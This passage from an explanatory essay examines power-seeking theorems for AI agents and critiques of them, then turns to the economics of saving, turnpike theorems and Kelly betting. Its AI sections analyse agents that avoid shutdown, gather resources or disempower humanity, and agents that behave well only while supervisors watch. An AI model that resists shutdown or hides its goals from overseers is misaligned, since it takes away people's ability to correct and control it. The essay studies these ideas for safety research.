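But the tendency can reverse if we change what the agent is rewarded for. In the opening position, the agent has five possible actions. Suppose only climbing down the ladder avoids death. If the agent is rewarded for its immediate action, at least four times as many goals favour one of the four fatal actions as favour the ladder. If it is rewarded for what happens later, most goals favour the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first kind of agent less worrying but also less useful. We have to decide what the agent cares about before we can count its goals.

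Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask which goals an agent could have learned in training, and consider every reward function under which its training behaviour would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so it could have learned to seek either the coin or the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

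Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue, and from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. Training therefore doesn't limit the rewards of the states ahead, so we can reassign those rewards freely. If there are n states that the agent can reach and keep returning to often enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

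"Often enough" means that the agent's discounted number of visits to the state must exceed one. With β = 0.95, a state where the agent can stay forever counts only if the agent can reach it within 59 steps. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative and that the agent gets the reward for shutting down only once. In Turner and colleagues' example, an agent that shuts down keeps receiving its reward forever, so Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions favour survival more. They also assume that training produces an agent with a goal, chosen at random from those consistent with its behaviour.

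Turner later became much more critical of the original work. In a note added to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* in May 2023, Turner calls the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner now thinks it gives a very unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. Rewards change how a neural network behaves, but the trained network need not be trying to maximize reward. Turner considers the paper with Tadepalli more realistic in this respect.

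### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad criticizes the inference from the theorems to the conclusion that AI systems may permanently disempower humanity, so the criticism would apply even if the mathematics described real AI systems perfectly. Thorstad distinguishes three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Together, these two make up Bostrom's thesis. The third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is the claim that many agents would be likely to pursue such things so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

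Thorstad's bank robbery example, in which money is useful but not worth stealing, illustrates why the second claim doesn't follow from the first. The third claim requires still more, because an agent may pursue something without doing so at everyone else's expense. Thorstad thinks most people don't try to rule the world partly because they wouldn't enjoy it, and not only because they expect to fail.

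Turner and colleagues' main result is about avoiding shutdown. Thorstad argues that this belongs at a later stage of the argument, where it would explain why people couldn't switch off an AI system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the system would be trying to do so. The conjecture about resources could provide that explanation, but Thorstad finds little support for it in the theorems.

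One could argue that an agent needs as many resources as it can get to keep its options open and to stop people from closing them. Thorstad replies, following Gallow, that disempowering humanity could also close options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. And an agent that prefers to keep its options open need not do everything it can to protect them. Another argument is that agents seek POWER, and that POWER is power in the ordinary sense. But having more POWER only means being better able to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would also seek it.

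In his next objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by Turner and colleagues' reasoning most goals favour going there.

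Suppose a very patient agent can settle in any of five states if it stays active, or in a single shutdown state. With independent random rewards, it has a one in six chance of preferring shutdown. If we replace shutdown with 50 Dreamland states, the chance that it prefers one of them is 50 in 55, or about 91%.

If this would work, we could easily avoid the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland. If it wouldn't, because a sensible agent would regard all the ways of counting sheep as much the same, then the number of states isn't what matters. In that case, we can't infer that an agent will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is only one state. Thorstad has some sympathy with this second answer, and it seems right, since someone who wants to build a bridge doesn't care which sheep they count.

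The last objection is that we may not learn anything about how an agent will behave by reassigning its values. Thorstad imagines choosing whether to help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four options, and 18 of them make a crime the best option. But this doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit a crime, and neither would adding more crimes to the list, because most of the alternative values were never likely given how people learn what to value. Thorstad thinks the same could be true of a superintelligent system with imperfect but reasonably good training.

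*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier and longer version of the critique, adds that these models do not cover what designers will choose. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Bit Universe, for example, the designers could give the most weight to the region where people live, and the agent would then prefer to bring energy into that region. Thorstad also objects to treating an agent as wise enough to defeat humanity but not wise enough to understand why it shouldn't.

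### How a defender could reply

Krakovna and Kramar's work offers a partial answer to the example of the old lady, because they reassign only the values that an agent's training has left open. Thorstad's upbringing presumably included many lessons about robbery, but an AI system's training can't include a real opportunity to take control of the world, so its values in that situation may be much less settled.

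How much less depends on whether lessons from familiar situations carry over to new ones. Thorstad expects them to carry over better as training becomes broader, and reports that the language model GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner. Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that the learned goal is chosen at random is the opposite extreme. Their own example, CoinRun, doesn't fit it well, because the agent there learned a wrong goal that was simple and closely related to the right one.

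*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a different reason for concern, which doesn't depend on counting goals. An agent with unwanted goals may realise that its supervisors would penalise it for acting on them, and so behave well while they are watching. It then gets high rewards, which reinforce the goals that led it to behave well. If this is right, good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good values, and so is a language model's polite refusal. Whether training works this way is an empirical question that the power-seeking theorems don't help to answer.

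Even an agent with unwanted goals might not pursue resources to a catastrophic degree. Tarsney gives the best reply, which is that instrumental convergence results are more likely to predict what AI agents will do if they get a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power. Most people have never had such a chance, so their modest ambitions may not tell us much about an agent that does. Tarsney doesn't try to defend the whole argument that power-seeking makes advanced AI catastrophically dangerous, and the reply applies only to agents that care about what they can achieve with power and not about how they get it.

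## The view that returns and patience decide

Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents will usually gather resources. Economists who study saving would add that the agent must also gain something by waiting, which depends on the return factor R. In the simplest models of saving, the product of R and the discount factor β determines whether a stock grows or shrinks, and the curvature of the agent's utility affects only how fast.

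These models build on the problem of how much of a stock to consume now and how much to carry forward. In *Explicit Consumption Functions with Borrowing Constraints*, Roulleau-Pasdeloup (2025) traces this problem to at least 1928 and quotes a textbook that calls it the "common ancestor" of modern macroeconomics.

### Balancing one period against the next

Suppose an agent eats one sack of grain less this year. Write u′(c) for the utility of one more sack when consumption is c. The sacrifice costs the agent u′(c) at this year's consumption. The sack becomes R sacks next year, each worth u′(c) at next year's consumption, and the agent multiplies their value by β because they come a year later. If the gain is larger than the cost, the agent should save more, and if it is smaller, the agent should save less. Under the best plan, the two are equal:

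**u′(consumption now) = βR × u′(consumption next period)**

Economists call this the Euler equation. It doesn't hold for an agent that wants to consume more than it has but can't borrow. That agent consumes everything, and one more sack now would be worth more to it than R sacks later.

With constant curvature ρ, u′(c) is c^(−ρ), and the equation becomes:

**consumption next period ÷ consumption now = (βR)^(1/ρ)**

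Consumption rises over time if βR is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Greater curvature (a higher ρ) slows the rise or fall but can't change its direction.

With β = 0.96, the dividing line is a return of about 4.2% a period (R = 1/0.96). Economists call this figure the agent's discount rate. A stock that grows at 3% compounds, but an agent with this discount rate and no other income will consume slightly more than the growth, so the stock will shrink.

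### The share saved and the growth of the stock

Toda (2017), in *Discrete-Time Dynamic Programming*, shows that if an agent has constant curvature and no other income, it should consume exactly twice as much in every period when its stock is twice as large. With an endless future and a fixed R, the best plan is therefore to save the same share of the stock each period, whatever its size.

The stock and consumption must then grow at the same rate. Saving a share s multiplies the stock by R × s, and this has to equal (βR)^(1/ρ). Dividing by R gives the share:

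**share saved = β^(1/ρ) × R^((1−ρ)/ρ)**

**growth of the stock = (βR)^(1/ρ)**

At R = 1, this is the rule for the cake-eating problem. The table shows the share saved when β = 0.96 and, in brackets, the factor by which the stock changes each period.

| Return factor | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0.97 | 89.4% (0.867) | 96.0% (0.931) | 99.5% (0.965) |
| R = 1.00 | 92.2% (0.922) | 96.0% (0.960) | 98.0% (0.980) |
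| R = 1.05 | 96.8% (1.016) | 96.0% (1.008) | 95.6% (1.004) |
| R = 1.10 | no best plan | 96.0% (1.056) | 93.4% (1.028) |

In the last column, the agent saves a smaller share of its stock as the return rises, but the stock still ends up larger. At R = 0.97, it saves 99.5%, and 100 units shrink to about 49 after 20 periods. At R = 1.10, it saves 93.4%, and 100 units grow to about 172 over the same time.

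This happens because a higher return has two effects. Each saved unit yields more consumption later, which is a reason to save more (the *substitution effect*). But the agent is also richer and can consume more both now and later, which is a reason to save less (the *income effect*). The income effect is stronger when ρ is above 1, the substitution effect is stronger when ρ is below 1, and the two cancel out when ρ = 1.

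*Finite-horizon Optimal Consumption and Investment with Costly Income Adjustment* (2026) has a similar reversal at ρ = 1. In its model, an investor can use savings to buy a permanently higher income. A later retirement date makes the investor richer over a lifetime, but it also makes extra income a better purchase. While the investor is buying income, a later retirement date never lowers consumption relative to income if ρ is above 1, and never raises it if ρ is below 1.

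We can't infer from a high share saved, such as the 99.5% here, that an agent is accumulating anything. Over its whole future, this agent eats only about 15 of its 100 units, and the other 85 spoil. It has no other income, and with ρ = 2, a period with almost nothing to eat is disastrous. So it keeps something for every future period, even though most of what it keeps will be lost.

A secure income removes this fear. In Roulleau-Pasdeloup's model, an agent with a constant income and βR below 1 uses up its store in a finite time and then lives on its income. Suppose the agent has 100 units that keep perfectly and an income of 5 per period, with ρ = 2 and β about 0.96. By Roulleau-Pasdeloup's formula, it starts by consuming nearly 11 per period, gradually cuts back, and runs out of stored units after about 39 periods. This agent is fairly patient and loses nothing by storing, but it has no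 lasting reason to hold a stock.

### When waiting is always better

The table has no number for ρ = 0.5 and R = 1.10 because the agent has no best plan in that case. The formula would give a saved share of about 101.4%, which is impossible.

When ρ = 0.5, the agent can improve any plan that has a finite total value and includes some consumption by postponing it one period. The agent consumes nothing now, so its stock grows by 10%, and it can then follow the original plan with every amount 10% larger. Utility is proportional to the square root of consumption, so each amount is worth about 4.9% more. Discounting for the extra period takes off 4%, so the postponed plan is worth 0.96 × 1.049, or about 1.007 times the original. Each further postponement improves the plan again, but an agent that postpones forever never consumes anything, which is the worst plan. Other plans, such as consuming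 an ever smaller share of an ever larger stock, have infinite totals, and the agent can't use those totals to rank them.

A deadline solves the problem. Under Toda's formula for finite lives, an agent should consume about 4.1% of its stock now if it has 20 more periods after this one, and about 0.5% if it has 100 more. The share approaches zero as the deadline moves further away.

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a similar puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. Unlike ordinary wine, which eventually goes bad, a bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever. Whichever year we choose to drink it, the next would have been better, but if we always wait, we never drink it.

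This problem can arise even if the wine doesn't compound. Its quality could approach a ceiling in smaller and smaller steps, and next year's wine would still be better than this year's. But here some impatience is enough to give an answer. A drinker with β = 0.96 should open the bottle once its quality is rising by less than about 4.2% a year. The same impatience doesn't give the agent with ρ = 0.5 an answer, because its stock can keep growing by 10% forever.

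Charitable foundations have faced this problem. *When Time Isn't Money* criticises an analysis by the consultancy McKinsey, which assumed that a foundation's grants earn a social return of 15% a year and its investments earn 10%. On those figures, the foundation should give away all its money immediately. But if its grants returned 9.9%, by the same reasoning it should never make a grant. The results are this extreme because the calculation has no curvature, meaning that the thousandth grant is assumed to be as useful as the first, so there is no reason to spread grants out over time.

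In a later paper, *Against Optimality*, Pollock argues that outside simplified problems, every plan normally has a better alternative, because one can usually improve a plan by adding another worthwhile step. An office robot that plans to deliver a document could plan to deliver it and then recharge its battery. It would be absurd to conclude that the robot shouldn't adopt any plan. Pollock proposes that an agent considering a new plan should compare its whole collection of plans with and without the new one. By this standard, someone with no plan to drink the wine would do well to adopt a plan to drink it in ten years.

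But in ten years they could do better by waiting another year. They would avoid this problem if they could bind themselves to a date. Some philosophers therefore defend standard decision theory by arguing that a decision rule isn't flawed if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should reject it. If Meacham is right, "keep the stock as long as it is growing fast enough" can be bad advice even when each step looks sensible.

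### Accumulating without limit

So far the agent has known exactly what will happen. *Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty* (Chamberlain and Wilson, 2000) lets both income and returns vary at random. Its consumer lives forever, discounts the future at a constant rate, and always benefits from more consumption, but each increase adds less than the one before.

If the long-run return is higher than the discount rate, then with probability one, consumption eventually rises above any given level and stays there. The only requirement on income is that the consumer receives some at some point. This agrees with the formula, where consumption grows whenever βR is above 1.

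The result is more surprising when the return exactly equals the discount rate (βR = 1). If income is certain, consumption usually settles at a finite level. For example, an agent with no store and an income of 5 sacks each period will eat 5 sacks each period forever. But suppose its income each period is either 4 or 6 sacks, with equal probability. Its average income is still 5, but its consumption now eventually passes 50 sacks, then 5,000, and so on. Since its income never exceeds 6, its store must also grow without limit. The theorem describes only what happens in the long run, so this growth could take an extremely long time.

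In their proof, Chamberlain and Wilson track the value to the agent of one more unit of stock. The agent can always keep the unit for another period, so its value now is at least βR times its expected value next period. When βR = 1, the unit's value is therefore never expected to rise. Joseph Doob proved that a quantity that is never negative and never expected to rise must converge to a limit.

Suppose the value of an extra unit settles at some positive level. Consumption must then settle too, say at 5 sacks. But income keeps varying, and it could always add up to noticeably more or less than the agent needs to eat 5 sacks forever. If it adds up to less, the agent can't keep eating 5, and if it adds up to more, the stock grows without limit and eating only 5 would be foolish. Consumption therefore can't settle, so the value of an extra unit must fall towards zero, which happens only if consumption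 grows without bound.

The proof requires future income to stay random enough that, at every point, its discounted value has at least some fixed chance of falling outside any sufficiently narrow range. A single coin toss in the first period wouldn't be enough, because the agent would know all its future income afterwards.

When returns are also random, Chamberlain and Wilson use the average logarithm of the return rather than the ordinary average. Suppose a store is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.7 each period, with equal probability. The ordinary average is 1.10, but one good period and one bad period together multiply the store by only 1.05, or about 2.5% growth per period. The average logarithm corresponds to this lower figure. An agent with β = 0.96 has a discount rate of about 4.2%, so this asset falls short of it, though a guaranteed 10% return would exceed it.

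The theorem doesn't require agents to be *prudent*. Economists call an agent prudent if the value of an extra unit falls more and more slowly as consumption rises, which makes saving more attractive when future consumption is uncertain. Chamberlain and Wilson also consider it "a bit misleading" to explain the result by risk aversion, because this would account for larger stocks but not for endlessly growing consumption.

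They illustrate this with an agent that is risk-averse but not prudent, lives for a fixed number of periods, and has an income as likely to drift up as down. Its best plan is to consume its income each period. Making the income more uncertain doesn't change this plan, and consumption doesn't tend to rise. Chamberlain and Wilson admit that they couldn't find an explanation for the case with infinitely many periods that didn't rely on theorems like Doob's.

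Açıkgöz (2015), in *On the Existence of Equilibrium in Bewley Economies with Production*, studies households with random earnings and βR slightly below 1, and proves that their average savings grow without limit as βR approaches 1. The proof depends on the fact that households sometimes run out of savings and can't borrow, so savings are their only protection against a long run of low earnings. As βR approaches 1, they forgo less and less consumption by holding more savings. The proof uses neither Doob's theorem nor prudence.

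In Açıkgöz's paper, if people can choose how much to work, the very rich stop working, so their earnings are no longer random and their stocks stay finite even at βR = 1. The paper also shows that stocks can grow without limit even when βR is below 1, if earnings are random enough and agents dislike a gamble of a given size just as much when they are rich as when they are poor. More commonly, an agent with βR below 1 and an uncertain income has a finite target, as in *Conditional Impatience and Concavity of Consumption Functions* (2026).

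### Why the very rich might save nearly everything

An agent can accumulate forever while consuming a steady share of its stock, as the agent in the table that saves 93.4% does. In *A Theory of the Saving Rate of the Rich*, Ma and Toda (2020) ask when the share saved instead approaches 100% as an agent gets richer. Their agent has constant curvature, random returns and other income, and it is impatient enough that βR is below 1 on average.

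For a very rich agent, other income hardly matters, and the share saved depends on the average of β × R^(1−ρ). If returns are independent from one period to the next and this average is below 1, the share saved approaches the average raised to the power 1/ρ, which is the earlier formula with an average in it. If the average is 1 or more, the share saved approaches 100%.

Suppose β = 0.96 and a store is multiplied by 1.2 or 0.85 with equal probability. When ρ = 2, the average is about 0.96, and a very rich agent consumes about 1.8 of every extra 100 units. When ρ = 4, the average is about 1.06, and the agent saves almost all of the extra units. Higher curvature gives unlucky outcomes more weight in the average, because an agent whose store has just shrunk needs each remaining unit more.

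*Asymptotic Marginal Propensity to Consume* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, explains why economists hadn't noticed this possibility. If β and R are constant, with R at least 1 and βR below 1, then β × R^(1−ρ) is also below 1. So when stores don't spoil, the result requires random returns or random discounting.

But it can happen with a store that spoils at a constant rate. If β = 0.96, ρ = 2 and the store loses 10% each period, the figure is 0.96/0.9, or about 1.07. A very rich agent with some other income would then save nearly every extra unit because so little of what it saves will last, though its store would still shrink by about 10% each period.

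Ma and Toda also test whether their explanation is realistic. In a model based on US data, the share saved by the rich approaches 100% if ρ is above about 3, which they consider moderate. The model also roughly matches the observed concentration of wealth at the top. They cite Norwegian records in which saving rates rise with wealth among households with positive net worth.

This explanation doesn't work in every model. According to *Consumption and Wealth Tails in Heterogeneous-Agent Models*, one of the conditions economists use to keep the distribution of wealth stable also forces households to consume at least a fixed share of their wealth. Under that condition, the share saved can't approach 100%.

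*A Theory of Saving under Risk Preference Dynamics* (2025) offers one rival explanation, in which people save because they may become less risk-averse later and more willing to turn wealth into consumption. This possibility alone can push the saving rate of the very rich to 100%. Another explanation, from *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption*, is that the rich mainly want wealth for its own sake. If so, their saving is little evidence for or against instrumental convergence.

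### What the rule takes for granted

The Euler equation assumes that the agent's utility is *additive*, meaning that a plan's value is the discounted sum of what the agent gets in each period. *Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets* (2026) relaxes this assumption for households that are especially averse to uncertainty about their whole future. When βR is below 1, each household still has a single best plan, and richer households still consume more. But the Euler equation gains a factor that reweights next period's possible outcomes, so βR and curvature alone no longer determine the balance between saving and consuming.

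Final-state goals are a more serious exception. Suppose an agent wants as much grain as possible in period 20 and doesn't care what happens before then. It will save its entire stock until period 20 whether R is 0.97 or 1.10, and β has no effect on its choice. Turnpike theorems deal with goals of roughly this kind. Much of the literature on instrumental convergence, including Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, concerns such agents, and one can't use βR to predict what they will do.

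The rule also assumes that the agent always has a use for more. If an agent can use no more than 10 sacks a period and its store grows by 5% a period, it needs only 210 sacks, because it can eat 10 and the remaining 200 will grow back to 210. Once it has them, it has no reason to acquire another sack, even if βR is above 1, unless it wants a reserve or, like Bostrom's paperclip machine, keeps finding ways to be more certain of success.

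A limit on total utility doesn't have the same effect. Suppose c sacks are worth c/(1 + c), so that 9 sacks are worth 0.9 and no amount is worth more than 1. This agent still gains a little from its thousandth sack, and Chamberlain and Wilson's theorem applies to it. Their theorem assumes that utility has an upper and a lower limit, which, as Ma and colleagues point out, excludes the constant-curvature formula that economists use most often. Someone who hoped to make an agent modest by limiting its utility would therefore also have to make sure it could be fully satisfied.

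Finally, the basic model takes R as given and includes no rivals. Suppose β = 0.96 and a store grows by 5% each period, so βR is 1.008 and the agent accumulates. If other agents steal 2% of the store each period, R falls to 1.029 and βR to about 0.988, so the agent runs its store down. It might instead spend resources on guarding the store, but the model doesn't include that choice.

Rivals can also lower the return without stealing. If everyone in an economy had βR of at least 1 and an uncertain income, consumption would eventually grow without bound and exceed the supply of goods. Stachurski and Toda (2019), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity*, conclude that the return must settle where βR is below 1. At that return, rich agents consume more than the interest they earn, so their fortunes tend to shrink towards a level their other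 income can support.

Stachurski and Toda prove that in such an economy, wealth can't be more concentrated at the very top than income is. In reality it is much more concentrated, so at least one of their assumptions must be wrong for real people. They assume agents live forever, earn a riskless return, and have constant discount factors. They show that relaxing any one of these assumptions can produce the very large fortunes we observe.

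An unusually patient agent could therefore accumulate a great deal in a world of less patient ones. If the others have β = 0.95 and the return settles at 4%, their βR is 0.988, while the patient agent, with β = 0.98, has a βR of about 1.02. It could keep accumulating until its own store was large enough to push the return down.

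## When growth makes one path best for every goal

A farmer has one unit of stock and ten periods, and wants only to have as many sheep as possible at the end. Because this is a final-state goal, the farmer will save everything whatever the value of βR, and only has to choose what form to save it in.

An agent can hold sheep from the start. The flock grows by 10% a period, so after ten periods one unit becomes 1.1^10, or about 2.6. Or the agent can hold seed, which grows by 50% a period, for nine periods and use the tenth to trade it one for one for sheep. That gives 1.5^9, or about 38.

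Now suppose a second farmer wants beehives and a third wants timber, which also grow by 10% a period. The calculation is the same, so all three should hold seed for nine periods and make different choices in the tenth. Until then, nobody could tell from their behaviour which farmer wanted what.

This is much stronger than the claim that resources are useful for most goals, because here different goals share almost all of their best plan, including what to hold and when. The detour through seed takes one period without growth, but its advantage multiplies every period after that, so it is worthwhile only if there is enough time. With one period left, the farmer should hold sheep (1.1 against 1), but with two, seed is better (1.5 against 1.21). Even if the trade destroyed nine-tenths of the seed, the detour would be worthwhile for anyone with nine periods or more.

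If seed spoils by 5% a period instead, only 0.63 units are left to trade after nine periods. Each farmer should then hold their preferred good from the beginning, and the three plans have nothing in common.

### The fastest-growing mix

In most economies, no single good grows by itself. John von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945) describes an economy in which people make goods from other goods. Each process uses up certain quantities of goods and yields other quantities one period later. A worn machine counts as a different good from a new one, so the model can include things that decay. Von Neumann assumed that doubling every input doubles every output, that labour and natural resources never run short, and that people reinvest everything beyond the necessities of life.

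Suppose one process turns two oxen and four sacks of grain into three oxen and six sacks. Someone who holds oxen and grain in that ratio can grow both by 50% a period. Someone with twenty oxen and four sacks can use only two of the oxen. So a stock's growth rate depends on its mix of goods. Von Neumann looked for mixes in which every good grows by the same factor. He proved that there is a largest such factor, and that it equals the lowest interest factor (one plus the interest rate) at which no process makes a profit.

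Von Neumann pointed out that this largest factor could be 1 or less, because all the available processes might be unproductive. Suppose the three farmers' sheep, hives and timber all lose 20% a period and seed loses 5%. The direct route now leaves 0.11 units after ten periods, and the detour through seed leaves 0.63. All three should hold seed again, even though it is shrinking too. Their plans converge because the return factors differ, and a stock can have the best return factor available without compounding.

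### The turnpike theorem

*Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry* (Khan and Piazza, 2009) traces the next step to a 1949 memorandum by the economist Paul Samuelson. He proposed that a long plan with fixed starting and final stocks should spend most of its time close to the path of fastest balanced growth. The idea is named after the turnpike, a kind of toll road. HET Website's *Optimal Growth* explains that a turnpike rarely runs from exactly where we are to exactly where we want to be, but on a long journey it is worth going out of our way to use it.

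According to SAET (2022), a society of economic theorists, this remained a conjecture until Roy Radner proved it in 1961. In Radner's *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal with Regard only to Final States* (1973), a reprint of the 1961 paper, the agent judges a path only by the stocks it ends with. Under certain conditions, every best path stays close to von Neumann's path except for a limited number of periods, and the limit is the same however long the path is. If the limit is 15, a plan for 20 periods might spend only 5 of them near von Neumann's path, but a plan for 2,000 periods must spend at least 1,985 near it.

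The farmer's problem shows how the proof adds up losses. If a unit of seed and a unit of sheep are each worth 1, planting everything multiplies the value of the stock by 1.5 in one period, the most the farmer can achieve. In a period with no planting, the value grows by a factor of at most 1.1, about 73% of that maximum. If the plan lasts T periods and the farmer plants nothing in τ of them, the final value is at most 1.5^T × 0.73^τ.

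We also know that the best plan can't do worse than planting until the last period and then trading, which gives 1.5^(T−1) sheep. Putting the two together:

**1.5^(T−1) ≤ value of the final stock ≤ 1.5^T × 0.73^τ**

Dividing by 1.5^T leaves 0.67 ≤ 0.73^τ, so τ can't be more than 1, however long the plan is. The plan's length also cancels if the fastest factor is below 1, so the argument doesn't need growth.

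The same calculation also limits smaller departures from the turnpike. If the farmer leaves at least a tenth of the stock unplanted, its value rises by a factor of at most 1.46, or about 97% of the maximum, and a best plan can do this in at most 15 periods. In the general proof, von Neumann's interest factor replaces the farmer's 1.5, and von Neumann's prices replace the valuation of 1 per unit.

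### What the theorem assumes

Radner considers two of the conditions especially restrictive. One is that the agent's ranking of final states be *homogeneous*, which means roughly that scaling up every final stock by the same factor scales up the state's score in a fixed way. This excludes agents that have no use for more than a certain amount. For example, a farmer who wants only two sheep can keep sheep, since the direct route gives 2.6.

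The other condition is that, at von Neumann's prices, only one direction of growth earns the maximum profit. If seed spoils, and sheep, hives and timber all grow by 10%, those three goods tie for the fastest growth and each farmer can accumulate a different one. McKenzie (1963), in *Turnpike Theorems for a Generalized Leontief Model*, weakened this condition by proving that paths converge to a set of mixes, called a facet, that contains the fastest-growing mix. For instance, if wheat and barley seed both grew by 50%, the farmers would all hold grain but might hold different proportions of wheat and barley.

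An agent also has to be able to get on and off the turnpike. Growing seed won't help a farmer who wants sheep unless the farmer can get seed to start with and trade it for sheep at the end. The growth has to last, too. At 50% a period, one unit of seed becomes about 400 quadrillion units after 100 periods, and the farmer would run out of land long before then. A shared path could still be best for as long as growth continued, but we couldn't use the theorem to work out what to do afterwards.

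Von Neumann's model assumes that production processes never change, but real technology does. *A Twisted Turnpike* (Keeler 1970) lets the production possibilities vary over time. If goods can substitute for one another smoothly enough, long efficient paths still stay close to each other most of the time, but the path they share is difficult to compute. This makes it harder to use instrumental convergence for forecasting, because agents with different goals could all behave alike for a very long time and we might still be unable to predict what they would do.

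### Goals that include the journey

Most agents care about what happens along the way as well as the outcome. HET Website describes a planner who values consumption in every period and must leave at least a certain amount of capital at a fixed deadline. If the deadline is close, the planner heads more or less directly for the required amount. If it is far away, the best path moves towards the one the planner would follow with no deadline, and leaves it only near the end.

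The turnpike here is the steady level of capital at which βR, the discount factor times the return on an extra unit of capital, equals 1. That level depends on the planner's patience, so planners with different discount factors have different turnpikes. Those with the same discount factor but different final requirements stay near the same turnpike in the middle of their plans.

Khan and Piazza prove a result of this kind for a forest. Suppose a plot yields 8 units of timber if cut at 20 years, 15 at 30 years and 18 at 40 years. The yield per year is highest at 30 years (0.5 units, compared with 0.4 and 0.45), so the largest steady harvest comes from a forest with a thirtieth of its land at each age from 1 to 30. Now suppose a planner inherits a forest with a different mix of ages and has to hand it on in the same condition. If the planning period is long enough, the best plan still keeps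 the forest close to the 30-year rotation for most of that period. The proof requires a condition on how the planner values timber, which rules out plans that do well while cycling forever. It doesn't require free disposal, an assumption behind the argument that more resources never hurt. In the model, trees always cover the whole plot, so the planner can't simply discard unwanted ones.

Markov decision processes also have a turnpike result, but it concerns deadlines rather than goals. Value iteration, one way to find a good plan, calculates the best action with one period left, then with two, and so on. Feinberg and He (2025) study processes with finitely many states and actions. For any discount factor, once enough periods remain, the calculated decisions are also optimal for an endless future. An agent with a distant enough deadline can therefore ignore it for now. The result holds for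 one reward function at a time, so two agents with different rewards may still start in completely different ways. Turner and colleagues would need a result closer to Radner's theorem to prove their conjecture that patient agents tend to gather resources.

### Investors with distant deadlines

A *portfolio turnpike* is a similar convergence among investors. Guasoni, Kardaras and colleagues (2013), in *Abstract, classic, and explicit turnpikes*, consider investors who care only about their wealth at a final date. As that date moves further away, the best portfolio for an investor with almost any utility function approaches that of an investor whose utility function has constant curvature.

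Because wealth keeps growing, an investor with a distant deadline will probably be rich when it arrives, so only the shape of the utility function at high levels of wealth makes much difference. Suppose an extra unit of wealth is worth 1/c to one investor and 1/c + 1/c³ to another, where c is the wealth they already have. With one unit of wealth, the second investor has a curvature of 2 and is considerably more cautious than the first, whose curvature is always 1. With 100 units, the 1/c³ term raises the value of an extra unit by only 0.01%, and the two investors are almost equally cautious. They should therefore invest alike today if they won't need the money for a very long time.

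This result requires compounding, unlike Radner's theorem. Guasoni and colleagues assume that the value of a safe investment grows without limit, which they call the main market assumption in this literature. If wealth stayed near one unit, the second investor would remain more cautious.

But the theorem doesn't lead all investors to the same portfolio. It requires their marginal utilities to match at high wealth, and investors with constant but different curvatures never meet this condition, so each level of curvature has its own turnpike. In one standard model, shares return 4% a year more than a safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20%. An investor with ρ = 1 should then put everything into shares and one with ρ = 4 should put in a quarter, whether they are investing for five years or five hundred.

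Guasoni and colleagues apply their results to a retirement fund whose manager wants to maximise the combined welfare of members who differ in risk aversion. Over a long horizon, the manager tends to invest as the least risk-averse members would like. At high wealth, an extra unit adds far more to their welfare than to the others', so their welfare comes to dominate the total.

### Convergence by selection

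Competition might leave us with agents that behave alike, even if they have no reason to. John Kelly analysed a gambler who can bet repeatedly on favourable odds (*A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, 1956). Suppose each bet has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. The gambler's wealth grows fastest in the long run, typically by about 2% per bet, if each stake is 20% of current wealth. This is also the best plan for an agent with ρ = 1, because it maximises the average logarithm of wealth.

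An agent with ρ = 2 should stake only about 10%. Its wealth typically grows by 1.5% per bet, so after a thousand bets the first agent will typically have nearly 150 times as much as this one. An agent with ρ = 0 cares only about its average winnings, so it should stake everything every time. After 20 bets, it has on average 38 times its original wealth, but only because it has a 1 in 27,000 chance of having a million times what it started with, and in all other cases it has nothing.

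The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley developed this into a theory of markets in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992). If all traders save the same share of their wealth, those who invest to maximise the average logarithm of their wealth, and who judge the probabilities correctly, end up with almost all of it. After a long time, the owners of the largest fortunes would all have invested in much the same way.

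Samuelson objected strongly to treating Kelly's rule as advice, most memorably in a 1979 paper written almost entirely in words of one syllable. An agent who follows the rule will almost certainly end up richer than one who doesn't, if both play for long enough. But the agent with ρ = 2 is trying to maximise its own expected utility, not to end up richer than the other agent, so it should stake 10% however many bets remain. A longer horizon makes the Kelly agent more likely to be ahead without giving the agent with ρ = 2 any reason to copy it.

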